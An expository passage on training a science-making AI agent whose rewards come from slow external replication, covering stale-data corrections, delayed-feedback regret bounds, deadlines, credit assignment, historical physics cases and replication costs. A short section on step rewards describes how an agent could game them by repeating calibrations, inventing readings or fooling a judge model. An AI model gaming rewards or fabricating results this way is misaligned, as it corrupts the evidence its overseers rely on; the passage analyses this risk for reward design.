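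Engineers have studied staleness closely because they create it on purpose. In *asynchronous* training, some processors generate new trajectories while others update the policy. This avoids waiting for the slowest trajectory, but each trajectory is a few policy versions old by the time the algorithm uses it. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a lag of one version as widely adopted and warns that a longer lag can harm convergence. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), longer maximum lags slowed early learning, most clearly at eight versions. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, a run with a lag of one stayed near 0.30 on the evaluation benchmark, while one with a lag of eight peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

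Reusing one batch for many updates causes the same mismatch. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that clipping became essential for stability once a batch was used for even a few updates.

Better corrections extend the limit considerably. *COPC* (2026) adjusts both the weight of each stale sample and the estimate of how good its outcome was, and its gains persisted at a lag of 64 steps. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), Tian, Xie and Wei generated a large batch of responses and trained on it for 1,024 updates before generating another. Standard clipping discarded so much of the stale data that accuracy levelled off early. A much looser clipping range of 0 to 5 recovered the early gains, but training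 later collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses that had scored below their group's average. Repeated updates made the opening of these responses very unlikely under the current policy, yet the algorithm kept making large adjustments to the later tokens. Their fix drops the whole below-average response once any of its tokens becomes less than about one ten-thousandth as likely as it was originally. With that rule, training in four rounds matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models.

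A lag of "a few versions" is therefore common practice, not a fixed limit. But a replication delay is far longer than any of these lags. Li and colleagues' method reached its best accuracy in 2 hours 54 minutes, within the first 300 training steps, which implies at most about 2,500 steps a day. At that pace, the archive claim's two-day wait spans up to 5,000 policy versions and the instrument claim's 200-day wait up to 500,000. An agent that runs real experiments would probably train much more slowly, but even at a hundredth of that rate, 200 days would span 5,000 versions, about five times the largest lag Tian and colleagues tested.

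The size of each update matters as well as the number of versions. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the number of updates S between refreshes of the data-generating policy and the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so stability depended on the product S·η. If a run is just stable at S = 8, this rule would require a learning rate 62,500 times smaller at S = 500,000. Over the whole 200 days, the policy could then move only about as far as in eight ordinary updates. This extrapolation goes much too far beyond the experiments to be a forecast, but it does show that if updates were slowed to match the delay, the policy would hardly train at all. Song and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate may only postpone a collapse, so a long rise in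 reward doesn't prove that a run is stable.

A designer could instead pause training until the verdicts arrive. The agent would make a large batch of claims, wait for the replicators, and then train on the whole batch, which would still be fresh because the policy hadn't changed. Tian and colleagues used this schedule, but their rewards were available immediately because they came from an automatic check of mathematics answers. Four rounds would take about 8 days of waiting for archive claims and 800 days for instrument claims. Training on another reward during the wait would use the time better but make the stored claims stale again.

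Two of the usual remedies for staleness would cause problems under a gate. The first is to discard the oldest trajectories. Li and colleagues separate the lag that builds up while the agent produces a trajectory from the lag that builds up while the finished trajectory waits for training. Their filter counts waiting lag in full, and a replication delay is entirely waiting lag, so a filter of that design would discard instrument claims first. The second is Tian and colleagues' rule, which sometimes deletes below-average responses. With q at 0.10, nine verdicts in ten are negative, so most of what the replicators learned would be in responses that the rule might delete.

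### What the agent loses before the verdicts arrive

Until a replication finishes, the agent can't learn from its result, even with a perfect correction for stale data, and may go on making bad claims. Theorists measure the damage as *regret*, the reward a learner loses over its whole run compared with the best policy.

The simplest setting is a *bandit* problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options and each pays off with a fixed but unknown probability. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that in this setting

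regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ · Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the best option's average reward minus option i's, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of verdicts on option i that are outstanding at once.

Their method keeps a queue of verdicts for each option, and an ordinary learning algorithm draws from these queues as if there were no delay. When the algorithm selects an option whose queue is empty, the system keeps choosing that option in the real world until a verdict on it arrives. Verdicts on the same option are interchangeable, so the algorithm learns exactly as it would have without the delay. The only extra loss comes from the choices made while waiting, so the delay adds a fixed amount to the regret rather than multiplying it. Over a long enough run, the loss per claim shrinks towards zero.

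An agent that makes 1,000 claims a day with a 200-day delay will have made 200,000 claims before it sees the first verdict. Suppose it can search carefully, with a q of 0.10, or carelessly, with a q of 0.01, and each confirmed claim pays 100 units. A careless claim then earns 9 units less on average than a careful one. If the agent starts with the careless method and follows the queueing rule, it will make all 200,000 claims that way and earn 1.8 million units less than it would have with the careful method.

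Joulani and colleagues also analysed UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that favours options that look promising or that it has seldom tried. Without delay, its regret bound for these two methods and a million claims is about 123,000 units. The loss from the delay can therefore be nearly 15 times the loss from learning itself. With a two-day delay, the loss from the delay would be 18,000 units.

Because the penalty depends on how many claims are outstanding, an agent that makes claims faster does worse. An agent limited to 10 claims a day would have only 2,000 outstanding after 200 days. Capping the number of unresolved claims is an easy way to reduce the penalty, but it also limits how many real anomalies the agent can report.

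A scientific agent makes many choices before each claim, and its early choices affect which later ones are available. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied this harder problem and again found an additive penalty. It is proportional to

H · S · A · E[τ]

times a further factor that depends on the algorithm. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of possible situations (here S no longer means a refresh interval), A the number of actions, and E[τ] the average delay, counted in episodes. A toy laboratory with 10 steps, 10 situations and 5 actions gives 500. Multiplied by a delay of 200,000 episodes, that is 100 million, before the further factor. If an episode can earn at most 10 units, this is equivalent to 10 million completely wasted episodes, or 27 years at 1,000 a day. This is an upper limit on the loss,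 and actual losses may be much smaller. But a guarantee that permits 27 wasted years is of little comfort to a designer.

Both results assume that the chances of success stay fixed, but these could change if replicators tighten their standards or an archive runs out of unexamined data. Under the cautious assumption that an adversary chooses the payoffs, the delay multiplies the regret. One of Joulani and colleagues' methods for this case runs many copies of the learner, and each copy waits for its own verdict before choosing again. With 200,000 verdicts outstanding, the method needs 200,001 copies, and each copy makes only about five of the first million claims.

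*Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) extended the adversarial analysis to problems with many steps. In its model the agent sees its own trajectory immediately and only the score is late, as under a replication gate. Leaving aside the size of the problem, regret grows as √(K + D), where K is the number of episodes and D is the sum of all the delays. For a million episodes, each with a delay of 200,000 episodes, √(K + D) is about 447,000, compared with 1,000 without delay. A better algorithm can't remove this dependence. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound that also grows with √D, and its own algorithm matches that dependence on D.

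Whether these results apply to a gate depends on their assumptions about delay. Joulani and colleagues' additive result lets the delay depend on the option, so it can cover a choice between archive and instrument claims, but it requires the delay to be unrelated to whether the claim succeeds. Howson and colleagues draw every delay from the same distribution, which rules out a choice between fast and slow claims. Jin and colleagues allow delays and payoffs to be related, but each delay belongs to an episode and the agent's actions can't shorten it. They also assume a modest number of distinct situations, and nobody has proved comparable guarantees for a language model that designs experiments. The figure of 200,000 unanswered claims doesn't depend on any of these theorems, since it comes from multiplying 1,000 by 200.

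### Payment deadlines turn slow successes into failures

A designer who can't leave thousands of claims open indefinitely may set a deadline and treat anything unconfirmed by then as a failure. Statisticians call this *censoring*. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet studied it in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), which deals with online advertising, where a sale can come long after someone sees an advertisement. In data from the advertising company Criteo, about 35% of sales came within an hour, but about 13% came more than two weeks later.

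In Vernade and colleagues' model, an action succeeds with probability θ, and a success becomes visible after a random delay. The system stops checking after m steps, so the learner can't distinguish a late success from a failure. If τₘ is the probability that a success appears in time, the learner observes a success with probability θ·τₘ. Vernade and colleagues proved that in the long run the problem is as hard as one in which every success rate is multiplied by τₘ.

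Suppose verdicts on the instrument claim take 200 days on average and follow an exponential distribution, which fits the advertising data reasonably well. A deadline of 100 days catches 39% of the confirmations, so the apparent q falls from 0.10 to 0.039. Archive claims, which wait two days on average, lose almost no confirmations. If every instrument verdict took exactly 200 days, the agent would never receive a reward for one within the 100-day deadline. The deadline also slows learning, because the agent would need about 2.7 times as many instrument claims to tell a method with a q of 0.10 from one with a q of 0.05.

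A designer who knows how long verdicts usually take can correct for this. Vernade and colleagues count each attempt whose deadline has passed as only τₘ of an attempt. If 39 out of 1,000 instrument claims succeed before the deadline, the naive estimate of q is 3.9%, while the corrected estimate is 39/393, or 9.9%. The designer could correct the reward in the same way by giving a reward of about 254 instead of 100 for each confirmation that arrives in time.

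Vernade and colleagues assume that all actions share one known distribution of delays. A deadline then shrinks every apparent success rate by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. When delays differ, the order can reverse. If the instrument claim had a q of 0.20, twice that of the archive claim, a 100-day deadline would cut its apparent rate to 0.079, below the archive claim's. The correction would need a separate distribution for each type of claim, and a laboratory would have few past cases for estimating each one.

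The records also have to include negative verdicts. Vernade and colleagues note that if a learner is told only about successes and updates only on those reports, its estimated success rate for every option stays at 100%. The same would happen with a gate that reported only confirmations. The gate should also record "failed" and "not yet checked" as different outcomes, especially if F is above zero, because otherwise the agent will be penalized for a true claim that was slow to check.

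### Parity violation and the missing solar neutrinos

Physicists used to assume that nature obeys *parity*, meaning that the mirror image of any process can happen as readily as the process itself. In October 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that no one had tested this for the weak interaction, the force behind radioactive beta decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards then cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, lined up its nuclei with a magnetic field, and counted the electrons they emitted. More electrons emerged against the direction of the nuclear spin than along it, which could not happen if the weak interaction obeyed parity.

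Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich heard about Wu's early results on 4 January 1957. They had a suitable beam at Columbia University's cyclotron, and by 8 January they had found the same violation in muon decay. Both groups' papers reached *Physical Review* on 15 January and appeared together a month later. The second experiment used different particles, equipment and methods, so it would satisfy even a strict gate. With γ at 0.99 per day, a one-week wait would have reduced a reward of 100 to 93.

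The solar neutrino deficit took far longer to confirm. Raymond Davis put a tank of about 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid deep in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, where solar neutrinos occasionally turned chlorine atoms in the fluid into radioactive argon. In May 1968 his team reported fewer than half as many neutrinos as John Bahcall's calculations predicted. The team kept finding a deficit for decades, but always with the same tank. The first independent confirmation came in July 1989 from Kamiokande-II, a water detector in Japan that worked on a different principle and detected 46% of the predicted number.

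That wait of 21 years, or about 7,700 days, was only for confirmation of the observation, whereas Patel's longest waits were for a decision between theories. A reward of 100 would have shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻³² at γ = 0.99 per day, to 0.05 at 0.999, and to 46 at 0.9999. The explanation took even longer. In 2001 and 2002 the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed that many of the neutrinos change type on their way from the Sun, and Davis's tank could detect only one type. Bahcall's account of the Sun was right. Neutrinos without mass couldn't change type in this way, so the mistake was in the Standard Model of particle physics, which had treated them as massless.

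A gate with a ten-year deadline would have rewarded Wu and recorded Davis's result as a failure, although both observations were correct and each exposed a fault in accepted physics. Wu's result was confirmed in time because Garwin's group could use a beam that was already running, whereas confirming the solar deficit required a different kind of detector, large and sensitive enough to pick up the Sun's neutrinos. Vernade and colleagues' correction would not have helped Davis, because in 1968 there were no past verdicts from which to estimate how long such a confirmation takes.

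## Working out which decisions earned a late reward

When Kamiokande-II confirmed the solar neutrino deficit in 1989, it was clear whose claim it had confirmed. But when an agent has 200,000 unanswered claims, a reward could be for any of them. Even if the agent knows which claim the reward is for, that claim came out of a long investigation in which some decisions helped and others were useless or harmful. Working out which earlier decisions deserve a reward is called *credit assignment*.

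### Matching rewards to claims

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among K options, where each choice produces a reward after a random delay. At the end of each round the agent sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived, not which choices produced them. The queueing method of Joulani and colleagues fails here because it needs to know which option produced each reward to put that reward in the right queue.

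The solution is to keep choosing the same option for a long time. If the stretch is much longer than the delay, most of the rewards that arrive during it come from that option. The algorithm tries each surviving option in a long block, drops any whose average is clearly below the best, halves the gap it will tolerate, and starts again. Up to constant factors, the worst-case regret over T choices is

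with labels: √(KT log T) + K·E[τ]

without labels: √(KT log K) + K·E[τ]

where E[τ] is the average delay. The second bound holds if the agent knows the average delay and an upper limit on it, and if that limit is small compared with the length of the run. If the agent knows only the average, the delay term grows by a factor of log T.

In theory, then, the missing labels add almost no loss in the long run, but the constant factors are worse. Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated two options that paid off 50% and 60% of the time, over 250,000 rounds. With exponentially distributed delays averaging 50 rounds, one version of their algorithm had only just dropped the worse option by the end. The theory also assumes that every option has the same distribution of delays, so it doesn't cover a choice between archive and instrument claims, whose delays differ.

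The long blocks would be a serious problem for a gate. If verdicts take 200 days on average, about a tenth of the rewards in each block still belong to the previous method even if the agent keeps each method for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

Labelling each verdict with its claim's number avoids these problems and adds very little data, since six digits are enough to identify any of 200,000 outstanding claims. In the earlier calculation, an agent that credited each instrument claim with every later reward had to average over at least 4,900 claims to reduce the noise to the size of one claim's contribution. With labelled verdicts, the reward for a claim has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so nine claims are enough.

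### Following a reward back through an investigation

Labels don't help work out which decisions within an investigation earned the reward. Suppose the agent tests conservation of mass in eight steps: it chooses a reaction, calibrates its balance, seals the flask, weighs it, starts the reaction, weighs the flask again, analyses the readings and makes a claim. The agent then receives a reward of 100 or nothing, depending on the verdict.

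*Temporal-difference learning* handles this by keeping an estimate V of the reward the agent can expect from each point onwards. After each step, it moves the estimate for that point towards the estimate for the next one:

V(now) ← V(now) + α·[r + γV(next) − V(now)]

Here r is any reward received at that step and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1, every estimate starts at 0, and replicators confirm the first claim. Only the estimate for the last step changes, from 0 to 10. In the second investigation, the estimate for the seventh step moves a tenth of the way towards 10 and becomes 1. In the third, the estimate for the sixth step becomes 0.1. The estimate for the choice of reaction first changes in the eighth investigation, when it rises by 0.000001.

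Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that when the only reward comes at the end and the estimates start at zero, information about the reward travels back at most one step per trajectory, and its first effect is multiplied by the learning rate α at each step. The usual remedy, an *eligibility trace*, updates all the earlier steps at once but gives a step k places back a weight of (γλ)^k, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a number below one. With λ at 0.9 and γ at one, a decision 100 steps before the verdict gets about 1/38,000 of the weight of the last one.

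*Monte Carlo* learning avoids the slow relay by crediting every step with the result of the whole trajectory. The agent can then learn about the first step from the first verdict, but that step's credit also reflects everything that happened afterwards. Suppose calibrating the balance raises q from 0.10 to 0.12, and so raises the average reward from 10 to 12. The agent would need about 490 investigations with calibration and 490 without for the difference to equal its standard error, and about 2,000 of each for it to be twice the standard error. These figures are for one decision out of eight, and a real investigation might contain hundreds.

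### RUDDER and its successors

RUDDER is designed to remove the delay by moving the reward to the steps that made it more likely. A neural network with a memory goes through each finished trajectory and, after every step, predicts the final reward. The method then gives each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction.

Suppose the network predicts 10 after the agent chooses the reaction, 14 after the calibration and 25 after the agent seals the flask, and the prediction stays at 25 until the claim. The three steps receive 10, 4 and 11. If replicators confirm the claim, a correction after the last step adds the remaining 75. If they don't, the correction is −25. The total is 100 or 0, the same as the gate would have given. But calibration receives 4 in both cases, so its reward no longer depends on the luck of the individual verdict.

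Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing rewards in this way leaves the best policy unchanged as long as each trajectory's total stays the same, even if the predictions are poor. They also showed that in a perfect redistribution, each step receives the change in the true expected reward, the agent's actions don't affect the average of later redistributed rewards, and learning a step's value reduces to averaging its immediate rewards. These results assume a finite problem with no discounting. They don't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues say is difficult to prove.

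RUDDER was tested on small artificial problems designed to make the older methods fail. In one, an agent could run away from a bomb and collect small rewards on the way, or defuse it first for a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. In another, only the first two of 20 moves mattered, and the right ones lost the agent 50 immediately but earned it 150 at the end. RUDDER learned faster than every other method it was compared with at every delay tested, and its advantage over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the delay.

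The results on 52 Atari games were less impressive. RUDDER learned faster than the standard algorithm on 32 games and more slowly on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23, a split that chance could easily produce. It did considerably better on four games chosen for their delayed rewards. But each agent trained on 200 million frames, and a laboratory will never have nearly that many verdicts. The network, too, has to learn from verdicts that calibration matters. It reduces the number of verdicts needed only when it can apply a pattern learned in some investigations to others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that it has difficulty with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

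Later methods make the redistribution more stable or reduce the computation it takes. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) learn a reward for each step such that the rewards in a trajectory add up to its result. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* describes their method. Processing every step of a long trajectory takes a lot of computation, so the method samples a few steps at random and scales up the sum of their rewards to estimate the total. If it samples only one step at a time, it spreads the result evenly over the trajectory, but larger samples let it distinguish between steps.

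Treating a result as the sum of its steps works well for tasks such as measuring how far a robot has run, but poorly for replication. Suppose a claim earns 100 if it survives replication and 0 otherwise, and it survives only if the agent both calibrated the balance and sealed the flask. Suppose also that each combination of these precautions is equally common. If the learned reward for a step can't depend on earlier steps, the best fit predicts 75 for both precautions, 25 for either one alone and −25 for neither. An investigation with only one precaution would therefore have a positive predicted reward, although replicators would never confirm its claim. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, loosen the assumption by cutting each trajectory in two and learning a reward for each part as a whole. But the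 two rewards are still added together, so the same problem arises if the cut falls between the precautions.

*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) introduces Chunked-TD, a form of temporal-difference learning that lets credit skip the predictable parts of a trajectory. The method trains a model to predict what will happen next and replaces the fixed λ with the probability the model gave to what did happen. If a measurement runs for 200 uneventful steps and the model gives each one a probability of 0.999, about 82% of the credit passes through, compared with less than a billionth when λ is fixed at 0.9. A poor model does little harm, because the method then behaves like ordinary temporal-difference learning. However, the published tests cover only small problems in which the agent can store a separate value for every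 situation.

### Groups with nothing to compare

Most language-model agents learn by a form of Monte Carlo method. GRPO, which scores each attempt against its group's average, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a mistake and its later repair therefore get the same credit. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, each one matches the average and the group has no effect on the policy.

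If q is 0.10 and a group has eight attempts, the chance that replicators confirm none of them is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Larger groups lower this chance, but not by much if q is very low.

| Attempts per group | Groups with no confirmed claim, q = 0.10 | Groups with no confirmed claim, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 92% |
| 16 | 19% | 85% |
| 32 | 3% | 72% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 53% |

These figures assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic. All the attempts in a group concern the same task. If that task is to test one law under given conditions, the law either fails for all of them or for none. If every attempt ends in a claim and gets its own replication, the earlier figures (6.7% real violations, a power of 0.8 and a 5% false-confirmation rate) imply that 63% of groups of eight would be uninformative. In 85% of the remaining groups the law holds, so any attempt that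 training rewards was confirmed by mistake. If the replicators tested the shared claim only once, all eight attempts would receive the same verdict and the agent would learn nothing from any group.

A graded verdict could make some of the empty groups usable. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent to look up orders and change them in a database. They collected one batch of attempts, used it to make a single update under each of several reward rules, and compared the results on new tasks. The table gives average scores over five runs, except for random turns, which had four.

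| Reward rule | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, spread evenly over all turns | 0.563 |
| Three grades (0, 0.5, 1), spread evenly | 0.560 |
| Partial credit, concentrated on turns with visible progress | 0.510 |
| Partial credit, concentrated on random turns | 0.513 |

Training on success or failure alone made the agent worse in four of the five runs, while training with three grades kept nearly all the benefit of finer partial credit. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a rough grade lets the algorithm compare attempts when all of them have failed. Replicators could give a middle grade to an effect that was in the right direction but too weak to count as a confirmation. This would reward some chance results, though, because noise alone produces an effect in the right direction half the time.

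### Credit for single turns

The last two rows of that table show that simple ways of picking out the important turns can fail. A successful attempt needed five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups, but the checker could detect progress only when the database changed, and in 98% of attempts this happened in a single turn. Concentrating the credit on that turn was no better than choosing turns at random. In a simulated task, concentrating credit beat spreading it evenly only when the checker exposed about 80% of the necessary steps. A bare verdict on the mass experiment exposes one step in eight. Zhou and colleagues compared single updates on office-style tasks, so their results may not carry over to a full training run in a laboratory. Still, spreading credit evenly is a sensible default until a designer has better information.

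Other methods do have better information. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train agents to answer hard questions by searching a collection of documents. After each search, a frozen copy of the original model computes how probable the correct answer is, given everything found so far. If dₖ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k searches (plus a small constant), the next search earns

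log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

so a search that halves the remaining gap earns log 2, or 0.69, and a useless one earns nothing. The training combines this with the ordinary reward for a correct final answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches, the score of a small model rose from 7.2 to 35.6 and that of a larger one from 8.4 to 42.6. Both comparisons are with the untrained model, so they include the effect of the ordinary reward.

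TRACE depends on having a known answer. A designer could apply it to a confirmed claim by treating the claim as the answer and going back over the investigation. This wouldn't work for the nine claims in ten that replicators don't confirm, because some of them may be true. TRACE's measure is also close to AutoDiscovery's, which is a shift in the probabilities a language model assigns, so misleading readings from a faulty balance would earn credit if they supported the claim.

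*VETTA* (2026) trains a small additional network to estimate the value of each turn and of each token within it, using only the task's rewards, without a known answer. A small model trained this way solved 84.9% of puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, when the reward was sparse. Like RUDDER's network, VETTA's needs many finished trajectories, which take only seconds to generate in Sokoban.

Another option is to measure the value of a step directly. VinePPO, one of the methods that *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reviews, restarts from an intermediate point and runs several continuations to the end. This is practical for mathematics problems that a program can check. For the mass experiment, running eight continuations from each of eight steps would require up to 64 more replications to assign credit for a single claim.

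### Good luck and bad luck

Even perfect credit assignment can only identify which decisions led to the replicators' verdict, and that verdict is sometimes wrong. With the same figures for violations, power and false confirmations, 3,000 claims would include about 200 real violations. Replicators would confirm about 160 of these and miss about 40, and they would also confirm about 140 false claims. If the replications were smaller and had a power of 0.3, the agent would earn about 60 rewards for real violations and still earn about 140 for false claims.

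A correct verdict can also reward bad work. If a careless team had reported parity violation in 1956 because of a faulty counter, Wu's and Garwin's experiments would have confirmed its claim. OPERA's short-pulse repeat was sound work, but the claim still failed, so training on the outcome alone would discourage the repeat as much as the failure to check the cable.

Some of this luck averages out over many verdicts, because sound steps appear more often in the investigations that replicators confirm, but bad luck that depends on the method does not. A replication with 123 observations has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.10. If careful analysis leads the agent to report real but smaller effects, replicators will miss them more often, and training will discourage careful analysis. RUDDER's network would have the same bias, because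 its only information about what is true comes from the replicators' verdicts.

### Paying for good experimental steps

A designer could respond by rewarding the work itself, for example by giving a few units of reward when the agent calibrates an instrument, seals a flask or repeats a measurement with different equipment. These rewards arrive immediately, they give the algorithm something to compare in groups with no confirmed claim, and a careful agent keeps them even if the replicators miss a real effect. Language-model agents already train on rewards of this kind. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes TARL, a system in which a second language model judges each turn.

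The agent could collect these step rewards without doing useful science. Ren and colleagues warn that hand-made step rewards often lead to shortcuts, and that designers can hardly foresee them all. An average claim earns 10 units, so if each calibration earns 2, an agent can earn as much by calibrating the same balance five times, without waiting for a verdict. Rewarding only the first calibration stops the repetition, but the agent can still do it badly or invent the reading. A language-model judge may not notice, and Tao and colleagues caution that scores from models trained to judge steps can drift away from the correctness of the final answer.

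One defence is to treat each step reward as an advance on the reward given at the verdict. The agent gets 3 units for calibrating, and the gate later deducts 3 from the verdict reward, so the total is still 100 or 0 and extra steps earn nothing. However, the deduction has to allow for discounting. If γ is 0.99 per day and the verdict reward comes 200 days after the calibration, a deduction of 3 is worth only 0.4 at the time of the calibration, so the agent still gains 2.6. The gate would have to deduct about 22 to cancel the advance. A late label avoids this problem because it involves no discounting.

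But an early reward that the agent later loses no longer protects careful work from an unlucky replication result. To protect it, the designer has to let the agent keep some reward after a failed replication, and the agent can exploit that reward. The best compromise is probably a small reward, given once per investigation, for steps that the instruments record in logs the agent can't edit. That would cover weighing a standard mass but not choosing a good question or thinking of a mundane explanation, which are harder to check and probably matter more.

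Replicators could also report more than whether the claim held up. OPERA's final investigation traced the error to a cable and an oscillator, and a learner could use that detail to work out what to change far better than it could from the failure alone. If the gate required replicators to report which parts of the original work they had checked and where they had found a fault, their reports would expose more than one step in eight. However, finding OPERA's fault took months of work by people who knew the apparatus, and a designer would have to pay for such work on top of the replication.

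## What replication costs and how to buy less of it

From 2013 to 2020, the Center for Open Science and Science Exchange, a marketplace for laboratory services, tried to repeat important experiments from 53 influential cancer papers. Their Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology kept detailed records of its time and spending, which give real values for the delay D and the checking cost c. The running example only assumes these values. According to Errington, Denis and colleagues, in *Reproducibility in Cancer Biology*, the project planned 193 experiments and completed 50, from 23 papers.

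### How the cancer project lost three experiments in four

| Stage | Experiments left |
|---|---|
| Selected for replication | 193 |
| After exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| In protocols submitted for peer review | 97 |
| In accepted protocols | 87 |
| Started in the laboratory | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The team lost the most experiments before any laboratory work began. It could not design any replication from the published paper alone. For 68% of the experiments it obtained none of the original data, and for 32% the original authors gave no help or never replied. Some experiments became impractical, and the team dropped other viable ones to save money for work further along. In one case the authors agreed to share a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished more than a year later, so the team remade the plasmid.

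Of the 76 experiments that reached the laboratory, 51 needed changes to the agreed protocol, and the team made all the necessary changes in only 21. One experiment required at least 80% of the tumour cells to carry a working copy of a particular gene. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and advice from the original authors without reaching that level, and stopped as the costs rose. The original claim had neither passed nor failed, so a gate would need to record "could not be tested" as a separate outcome.

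The 50 completed experiments covered 158 effects. The Center for Open Science reports that 46% of these effects succeeded on more criteria than they failed, and that effect sizes were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers.

The whole process took a mean of 197 weeks: 90 for laboratory work, 30 for design, 19 for review of the protocol, 12 for preparation, 24 for analysis and writing, and 22 for review of the results. That is about 1,380 days, nearly seven times the delay assumed for the instrument claim. Discounting over that period would shrink a reward of 100 to 0.0001 with γ at 0.99 per day, and to 25 with γ at 0.999.

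The project budgeted $25,000 per paper but spent an average of $52,574 per replication study, or $1,524,640 in total. These figures exclude administrative staff and donated materials. The average is the total divided by the 29 studies with accepted protocols, although Errington and colleagues at one point call it a cost per experiment. Dividing the total by the 50 completed experiments gives about $30,500 per experiment.

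A replication gate could avoid some of this by rejecting claims that arrive without their protocol, raw data, code and sample records, which an agent can save when it makes the claim. The designer could also sign contracts with laboratories in advance, as Science Exchange had done, where quotes took six days on average. These measures would shorten the design stage but do little to shorten the 90 weeks in the laboratory.

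Cutting the protocol review would be a mistake. In a replication involving Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, the reviewers raised no objection beforehand to the use of different cell lines. After the result came out negative, they blamed the cell lines and wanted the team to call the result inconclusive. Without an agreed protocol, the team would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Charging the agent or the designer

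The designer pays the laboratory for replications under any reward rule, so subtracting c from the agent's reward saves money only if the agent then makes fewer claims.

| | Archive claim | Instrument claim |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent if the designer bears c | 9.80 | 1.34 |
| Value to the agent if the agent bears c | 8.80 | −48.66 |
| Value if the agent bears c, without discounting | 9 | −40 |
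| Confirmation probability needed to break even, without discounting | 0.01 | 0.50 |

If replication comes out of the designer's budget, the agent loses nothing by making hopeless instrument claims, while the designer spends 50 units checking each one. With the earlier figures for genuine violations and power, replicators confirm a genuine violation about once in 19 checks. The designer therefore spends about 19 units per confirmed violation on archive claims and about 940 on instrument claims.

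If the agent pays for replication, it stops making hopeless claims, but it also stops making instrument claims with a 40% chance of confirmation. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, even an instrument claim that was certain to pass would lose it money, because the discounted reward of 13.4 is less than the cost of replication.

Whether the agent should give up such claims depends on what R represents. If a confirmed claim is worth 100 to the designer and a check costs 50 in the same units, an instrument claim with a q of 0.10 isn't worth checking, and the agent learns from the charge to avoid it. But the designer may have picked 100 only because it was convenient for training. If a confirmed failure of an established law is worth 10,000, the same claim has an undiscounted value of 950 after the charge. So a designer who charges for checks has to set R realistically first, or the charge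 will push the agent towards claims that are cheap to check.

### Agents that pay to look

An agent could also choose when to run a check. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit problem in which the agent earns a reward from every choice but sees it only if it makes a query. Its score is the sum of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus a fixed cost for each query.

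A query cost for each observed reward slows learning. Worst-case regret over n choices grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are free to observe. For a million choices, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A learner that can't yet distinguish two similar options normally loses only the small difference between them each time it tries the worse one, but with a query cost it also loses that cost each time it observes a reward.

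The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it later, when the agent knows no more and has less time to use the answer. Knowing when to stop is difficult. One more observation seldom changes which option looks best, so a rule that evaluates queries one at a time stops too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries it would take to change the choice, and compare their total cost with the expected loss from committing immediately. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better across different query costs.

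A designer could copy this strategy by replicating every claim for the first year and none afterwards, but training would have to stop too. In the bandit problem, each option's chance of producing a reward stays fixed while it is unobserved. An agent that kept training on unchecked claims would again be rewarded for its reports alone. The analysis also assumes that each observation arrives as soon as it is requested, so it doesn't cover how many claims to check when results take 200 days.

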